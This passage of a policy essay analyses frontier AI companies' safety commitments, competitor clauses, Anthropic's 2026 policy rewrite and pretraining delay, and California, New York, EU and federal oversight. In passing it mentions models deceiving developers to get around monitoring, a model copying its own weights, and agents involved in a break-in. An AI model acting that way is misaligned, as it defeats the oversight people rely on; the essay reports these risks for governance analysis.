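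Northlake doesn't need to work out technical details, such as its exam questions or the design of its filter, two years ahead, as long as it sets the alarm score before it runs the test. It also shouldn't wait for certainty. Karnofsky argues that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, and that companies should publish imperfect commitments and revise them often, much as they do with their products.

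Anthropic deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined in 2023, hoping to define them later. OpenAI did much the same with its Critical level. This is sensible while nobody knows what the safeguards should be, but the definitions need a deadline. A natural deadline is when the company starts training the first model it thinks might reach the level. After that, the company will be writing the rule for a model it is already building.

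A company that revises its rules often can also revise a rule to escape it. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple, so that everyone would notice when a government broke them, and slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested that new rules for taxes and the money supply might take effect only after two years. That delay would be far too long for AI, because several generations of models can appear in that time.

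A shorter delay might work. Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, suggests that smokers who want to quit could fine themselves $100, payable to a politician they despise, for any cigarette they smoke without giving 24 hours' notice. They can still decide to smoke, but not on the spur of the moment. Similarly, Northlake could let itself tighten a rule at once but loosen one only after three months' public notice, and never for a model it has already trained. If the January rule turned out to be mistaken, Northlake would then have to keep a harmless Wren off the market or build unnecessary safeguards.

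## How companies relax or rewrite their commitments

If Northlake finds its January rule too burdensome in July, it could publish a new rule or use an exception in the old one, such as one that applies when a rival sells a similar model without safeguards. METR proposed such a clause in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole policy, largely because it no longer wanted to promise to stop while its rivals carried on.

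### Competitor clauses

The clauses differ in what must happen before a company can use them and in what the company must then admit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, shows that the second version of Anthropic's condition is much easier to meet than the first.

| Clause | When it applies | What the company may do | What it must disclose or argue |
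|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | The developer thinks the risk from others' continued scaling is unacceptably high and has exhausted other ways to prevent it | Keep scaling | Tell employees, the board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic's first version, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop | Loosen its restrictions | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
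| Anthropic's second version, October 2024 | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards for that danger, if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and they stay stronger than the other developer's | Announce the change and share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |

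METR's proposal would make the exception embarrassing to use, because a developer would have to admit that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate danger of catastrophe. The developer would also have to keep working with governments to limit scaling by everyone.

OpenAI would never have to make such an admission, because it can use its clause only if it judges that weaker safeguards would do little extra harm. That can be true when a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer also prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. But it doesn't stop both from lowering their safeguards almost to the level of a careless third company's. If their filters block 90% of attacks and the third company's block 40%, both could drop to 41%, provided they judged that the overall risk would barely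 change.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major launches, but it doesn't have to announce this as a relaxation.

Anthropic's current policy works the other way round. Under the earlier clauses, a company started with a strict rule and could loosen it. Anthropic now starts with no general duty to pause, and takes one on in certain situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are those past its AI research threshold:

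- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
- **Its competitors are safe.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until it at least matches them.

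Anthropic also makes a weaker promise. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither duty to delay covers what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four serious competitors, and each has a 70% chance of making a convincing argument for safety. The chance that all four do is only 24% (0.7⁴). The duty that comes with being ahead can also end before the safety work is finished. If Northlake had a five-month lead and needed nine months for that work, it could stop waiting once the lead was gone.

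Anthropic must write a report explaining its decision if it finds that the industry as a whole poses a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe both the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, although the trustees normally have no such veto.

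### A game with two companies

Anthropic bases its conditional promises on a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Whether one company's promise helps depends on how much its rivals would gain by ignoring it.

Suppose Northlake and one rival must each decide whether to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both release, each earns 1. A company that holds back alone earns 0.

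Suppose a company earns 4 by releasing alone. Northlake then does better by releasing, whatever the rival does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and earn 1, although both would earn 3 if they both held back. If Northlake pledges to hold back unconditionally, the rival still releases to earn 4 instead of 3, and Northlake earns 0 instead of 1.

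If releasing alone instead earns only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a company that rushes, each company wants to do what the other does. If Northlake pledges to hold back, the rival can earn 3 by holding back or 2 by releasing, so it holds back too. Without a pledge, the outcome depends on trust. If the rival thinks Northlake will hold back with probability *p*, it expects to earn 3*p* by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by releasing, so it holds back if *p* is above one half. In the version where releasing alone earns 4, the rival expects to earn 1 + 3*p* by releasing, which is always more than 3*p*, so it releases however much it trusts Northlake.

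Northlake's pledge to match the rival's choice to release or hold back works in both versions, as long as the pledge is binding and Northlake can see what the rival does. The rival can no longer release alone, so it chooses between 3 and 1.

| Northlake's pledge | If releasing alone earns 4 | If releasing alone earns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both release | Depends on trust |
| To hold back whatever happens | The rival releases | Both hold back |
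| To match the rival | Both hold back | Both hold back |

Anthropic argues as though the figure were 4. It wrote in its February 2026 policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Someone who thinks a reckless release would also ruin the company that made it would put the figure nearer 2 and see more value in a company going first.

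The game's payoffs include only what the companies earn. Whether the public benefits when one company stops depends on the type of danger. If five companies each run an independent 2% risk of losing control of a model in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%, which falls to 7.8% if one company stops. But someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one careless company, so stopping one prevents almost nothing if the other four offer the same help. The argument that a company adds little marginal risk is therefore stronger for misuse than for accidents.

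### Why verification is the hard part

A matching pledge loses its force if Northlake can't tell what the rival has done. Let *q* be the chance that Northlake notices when the rival fails to hold back, and *f* the chance that it wrongly accuses a rival that has kept its side. When releasing alone earns 4, a rival that releases earns 1 if Northlake notices and 4 if it doesn't, or 4 − 3*q* on average. A rival that holds back earns 3, unless Northlake wrongly accuses it and releases, so it averages 3(1 − *f*). The rival holds back only if:

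*q* − *f* > 1/3

The pledge works if Northlake catches 80% of violations and makes false accusations 10% of the time, but fails if those rates are 50% and 30%. Verification also has to improve as releasing alone earns more. If releasing alone earned 10, Northlake would have to catch at least 78% of violations, even if it never made a false accusation.

Northlake would see a rival's product launch on the day it happened, but would have much more trouble finding out how well the rival's filters worked, how securely it stored the weights, or what it was training. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgement. OpenAI sets a higher standard of proof for using its clause, but doesn't explain how it would "rigorously confirm" what a rival was doing.

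Companies also have commercial reasons to hide the evidence. The material that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment is the kind a rival would want to see before trusting Anthropic to hold back. If both companies trusted an inspector and gave it access, the inspector could report whether each was keeping its commitments without revealing the details.

Anthropic hopes companies will choose to demonstrate their safety in ways others can check. Until they do, a company whose promise depends on "strong evidence" about every competitor will rarely have to act on it.

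### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

In 2023, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy. Anthropic opened the October 2024 version by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, Anthropic would restrict both deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that it met the ASL-3 standard.

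Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, without any of this language. Williams and Freund list several other things that Anthropic removed or weakened:

- It no longer sets out safeguards two levels ahead, and the ASL-4 standards, which it had never clearly defined, are gone.
- Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves is now a recommendation for the industry, where it used to be a requirement for Anthropic.
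- Anthropic no longer promises a detailed argument that it has dealt with the risk of misaligned models once they reach its AI research threshold.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons have disappeared from the policy, and Anthropic didn't explain why.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for every frontier developer. The table summarises three of the four dangers in version 3.0.

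| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New biological and chemical weapons | Extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-backed thieves |
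| Automated AI research | Carry out ambitious security projects, monitor all critical AI development, test models for misalignment and publish the results | Make a strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons. The gap between what it recommends and what it expects to do is much wider for automated AI research, where it writes that it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI by itself.

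Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress in public and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. According to Anthropic, the first goals included finding more weaknesses in its models than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, and keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how long it should keep data. Both were first steps, and Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out.

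Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models, including some used only internally. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge a significant risk even if its own models add little to the risk from rivals' models. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the overall risk.

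Anthropic gave three connected reasons for the rewrite: the evidence on dangerous abilities had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The old promise had relied on a forecast about politics as well as one about technology. In 2023, Anthropic had expected some of these safeguards to be out of reach, but hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

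Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also argued that the old version's achievements included better filters, similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months, and ideas that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union used.

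### Reactions to the rewrite

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, which would have tempted it to call the added risk small even when it wasn't. Or it could have openly dropped the promise and offered something else. They prefer the third option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

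Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have shown the public that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits to a high risk and then justifies going ahead will cause much less alarm. They also point out that Anthropic largely assesses its own work, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without adding the reports. They are not sure that Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it has retained.

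Some of their suggestions would place little burden on Anthropic, such as setting a minimum number of staff to work on the roadmap's goals or requiring board approval before it releases models above a certain level. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem for its weaker promises should push harder for regulation.

The angriest complaints were about trust, because many people had believed the promise to pause was binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he accepts that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He calls the promise "implied", but Williams and Freund say others dispute that description.

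The documents partly support both sides. Anthropic used the words "commitment to pause" in 2023, so the promise was more than implied. But the competitor clause was there too, and by the second version it was broad enough to cover ordinary competition. Anthropic put that clause in a footnote and, according to Williams and Freund, did not correct people who took the promise as binding.

As described earlier, Habryka argues that Anthropic ignored years of warnings that it could not keep out state-backed hackers. If he is right, Anthropic benefited from a promise it had good reason to doubt it could keep. Such promises can help a company substantially with recruiting. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the thousands of people Anthropic had recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Someone who took a job because of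 the promise to pause can't easily undo that choice.

Karnofsky agrees that the highest security goals were a mistake, but he would replace them with achievable ones. Replacing them doesn't settle whether people who relied on the old promise should believe the next one. Anthropic can also change the roadmap's goals, but must do so publicly.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the policy. Amodei calls that strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. It works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that spreading good practices doesn't justify this speedup if even the best ones are "woefully inadequate", as he thinks they are. He adds that, by Amodei's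 account, a company can also set an example from second place.

The same objection applies to the current commitments about competitors. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety measures when those measures are strong. This protects the public only if the competitors' arguments for safety are sound, and Anthropic would judge those arguments itself.

### The November 2026 delay

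On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company had decided to require better security and alignment than it then had. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

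Anthropic took several other steps at the same time:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
- It moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Models already on sale were unaffected.
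- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Anthropic's policy did not require any of this. The company had said earlier in November that it met its AI research threshold, but Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic had no clear lead. He also did not present the delay as an effort to catch up with safer rivals. Since April, however, Anthropic had stated explicitly in the policy that it was free to pause in other circumstances.

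The delay probably did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect and produced a median estimate of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks, but by less than 2% in two or three days.

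Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", and it can be, even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, so the delay could hurt Anthropic's business a good deal. It also gives the company time to improve its security, a benefit that the forecast of capabilities doesn't measure.

The 14-day wait may matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic kept up the wait while AI was taking over its research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland welcomes these steps but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement.

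Karnofsky worried that the old policy could be read as requiring a pause lasting years. But Anthropic might have avoided that pause by using its competitor clause or by not declaring the threshold crossed. A six-week delay that happens may be more useful than a long one that the company avoids.

The delay shows that a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to. Anthropic also chose a good time to delay, before it had paid for the training run, when it had less reason to press ahead than it would have had with a finished model. The pause on releases could be a harder test, because it will apply to models that Anthropic has already paid to train.

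However, outsiders can't easily check any of this. In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether its security and alignment are good enough. Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham.

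Restraint was also easier for Anthropic than it might be next time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news and that it was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. OpenAI had halted some of its own training that autumn. Anthropic therefore sacrificed less than it would have if investors had objected or its main rival had been working at full speed.

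Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with some rough figures. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and 60% in anyone else's, it shouldn't stop alone. By that reasoning, Anthropic can wait six weeks but should start again before a rival overtakes it, even if the safety work isn't finished. If every company makes the same estimate about itself and its rivals, none will stop first.

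## What holds a response in place from outside

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. An outside body could limit this freedom by setting the capability threshold, checking the company's verdict or compelling a response. A much weaker option is to require only that the company publish what it has done. American state laws rely mainly on publication, but they also require a company to follow the framework it has written.

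### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for model weights and the risks of internal use, among other subjects.

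The state sets no thresholds of its own and doesn't specify how well a safeguard must work. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing, so a company that has promised only to consider a pause complies with the law if it considers one, even if it decides not to pause.

A firmer promise becomes enforceable. If Northlake released Wren while its red team was still getting past the safeguards, it would break its January rule, and California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, keeping Wren off the market cost $30 million a month, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about one day's delay. The law doesn't specify whether each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according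 to a California State Assembly analysis. A court ruling that Northlake had broken a public promise might hurt the company more than the fine, especially if its customers or investors cared about the breach.

Northlake could also take the easier route of changing the rule. The law gives a company 30 days after a "material modification" to publish the new version and a justification. Northlake could apparently loosen its rule on 1 July, release Wren on 2 July and publish its justification at the end of the month. This is nearly the reverse of the three months' notice suggested earlier. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification" either.

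Which document counts as the framework may also matter. OpenAI publishes a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties and keeps its Preparedness Framework for a broader set of practices, some of which OpenAI says go beyond what the law requires. If a court treated only the first document as binding, OpenAI could break a promise that appears only in the second and still comply with its framework. The law would still prohibit OpenAI from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

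No state official has to check a company's verdict before a release. The company publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to use any. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. The public can't see this summary.

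Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it under this law unless the agents' behaviour met that description.

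### New York's RAISE Act and the European code

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53, including the duties to follow a published framework and to explain any change to it within 30 days. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment in March 2026 lowered these limits from $10 million and $30 million.

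New York goes further in one respect. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of a new oversight office. For now the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contacts, not whether its models are safe. But the office belongs to the state's financial regulator, which has broad power to make and enforce rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The disclosure requirement could therefore become more demanding without a new law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act leaves out the outside audits that were in earlier drafts.

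The European Union's code of practice is technically voluntary, but it explains how to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show the EU's AI Office in some other adequate way that it complies with the Act.

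Companies that sign the EU's code also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide on that basis whether to go ahead, according to the summary of its fourth commitment on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. But a regulator sees their reasoning in time to object, because they must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. They must also reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months.

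The code also limits how low a company can set its standards. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a risk. Their security has to protect against non-state outside attackers and against insiders, including a model trying to copy its own weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice and would improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

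Independent outside evaluators should normally assess each new frontier model, though a company can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. That is about as long as the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and Astra's launch.

Europe's penalties are much larger. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, which equals the cost of keeping Wren off the market for ten months. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and refusing can lead to a fine. The Commission could therefore demand a response even if the company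 had cleared the model under its own framework. These enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026, so they have little history.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The company | The company | The company, using criteria it must justify |
| Duty to follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories of the code |
| Outside evaluation | The company must disclose how far it used any | The same | Normally required for each new frontier model |
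| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 15 days, if someone is injured or killed | 72 hours, on the same condition | 5 days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### What Washington did in 2026

The federal government has no equivalent law, but in June 2026 it made a company withdraw its models, which had not yet happened under any of these laws.

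An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. On 10 June, Amodei argued for going further and making testing mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

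Anthropic's framework didn't provide for any of this. The company had set its own thresholds, judged its own models and chosen its own safeguards, and the government overrode the result with a power meant for controlling trade. A government can act this way at any time, even after a launch, and the company's commercial reasons for keeping the model on sale matter little. Such action can also make later requests hard to refuse. OpenAI formally chose its own limits on GPT-5.6, but by then everyone knew what Commerce could do.

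The weakness is that companies can't prepare for a threshold they haven't seen. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Northlake can build a filter in spring if it knows in January what a dangerous result will require. If the rule is secret, Northlake can only wait, and it may put more effort into staying in favour with officials than into safeguards. An official could also withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

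On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) notes that the administration's "morally binding" pact relies largely on companies policing themselves. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

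The administration has meanwhile tried to weaken the state laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an earlier executive order that tried to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators are best placed to check a verdict if they can see the evidence and publish their findings. Both depend on agreements with the companies.

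Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it could have vetoed the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It can require narrow redactions, but these still hid much of the evidence behind METR's October assessment. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

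OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. OpenAI will have more outside assessors than Anthropic under these arrangements, but an agreed scope can leave out the most important question, and a delay of a few weeks could push publication past a launch.

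Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison helps explain their access but misleads about their power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it is doing. METR has no such power over Anthropic, and it keeps its access only as long as Anthropic consents. Amodei describes the arrangement as a voluntary and unilateral commitment, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one such commitment when circumstances changed.

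### Staff who report problems

Employees often know about a broken promise before an evaluator does. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. A large company must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its directors every quarter.

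If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard: it has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Legislators removed contractors from these protections late in the process, and New York's final act has no whistleblower protections. Kodama and Chen add that all California-based employees have separate protection when they report a breach of the law, which includes breaking a published framework, to the government or a manager. In Europe, signatories of the code promise not to retaliate against people who inform the authorities.

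SB 53 does not name any outside evaluator as a recipient of researchers' concerns. A researcher who takes a concern to METR instead of the attorney general may have no protection under that law, even if METR's staff work in the same building.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why this gap matters. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was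 handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because somebody can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, particularly when the work consists of giving an evaluator information. Outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable, whether OpenAI applied it evenly, or whether it would have dismissed people who had shared similar material for a commercial purpose. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because colleagues will draw their own conclusions about what is safe to tell an evaluator. A month later, OpenAI made METR one of its embedded assessors, which gives staff an approved route for some of these conversations.

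### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can also penalise a company after something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

The case is a useful test because OpenAI hadn't rated the research model involved Critical, so its framework required little of the company. If California wins, following a framework may not be enough to avoid liability, but if it loses, companies may conclude that they have little responsibility for harm done by an unreleased model. SB 53 doesn't rule out claims like California's, since its duties add to those in other laws.

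Foreseeability could depend on the warning signs that one of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. A company's own threat models and test results could serve as similar evidence in other cases. This gives companies a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to record fewer of them.

Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes. In the earlier example, Northlake bore only a tenth of the cost of a missed danger and would act only if it was more than 33% sure. If the threat of lawsuits raised its share to half, a missed danger would cost it ten times as much as a false alarm. It would then act above 9% (1 ÷ 11), much closer to the 4.8% that would be best for society. The effect is weaker for the largest disasters, because no company can pay for an epidemic and a court judgment comes too late to prevent the first one.

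### Proposals for binding thresholds

By late 2026, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking governments to enforce something like an if-then commitment. On 30 November, Amodei called on the government to block new models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that progress beyond successive thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports both essays.

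Amodei's proposal has five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
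- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** One version would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
- **Pacing.** Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

A law of this kind could provide the inspector that Northlake's matching pledge needed, and neither company would have to hold back alone. Amodei similarly argues that one company that defects can put the public at risk even if most are careful, so nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

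Somebody would still have to define the thresholds and decide how much protection is sufficient, which is where companies' own frameworks are weakest. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related objection, that a governance blueprint from OpenAI reads as a list of obligations even though several of them can't work until others are in place. An audit, for example, needs a standard to audit against.

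The most common objection is that China might catch up while American companies wait for permission. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China as well, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and stopping the theft and copying of models. If China gets around these controls, a strict domestic limit becomes harder to justify, although safeguards against misuse would still be worth having.

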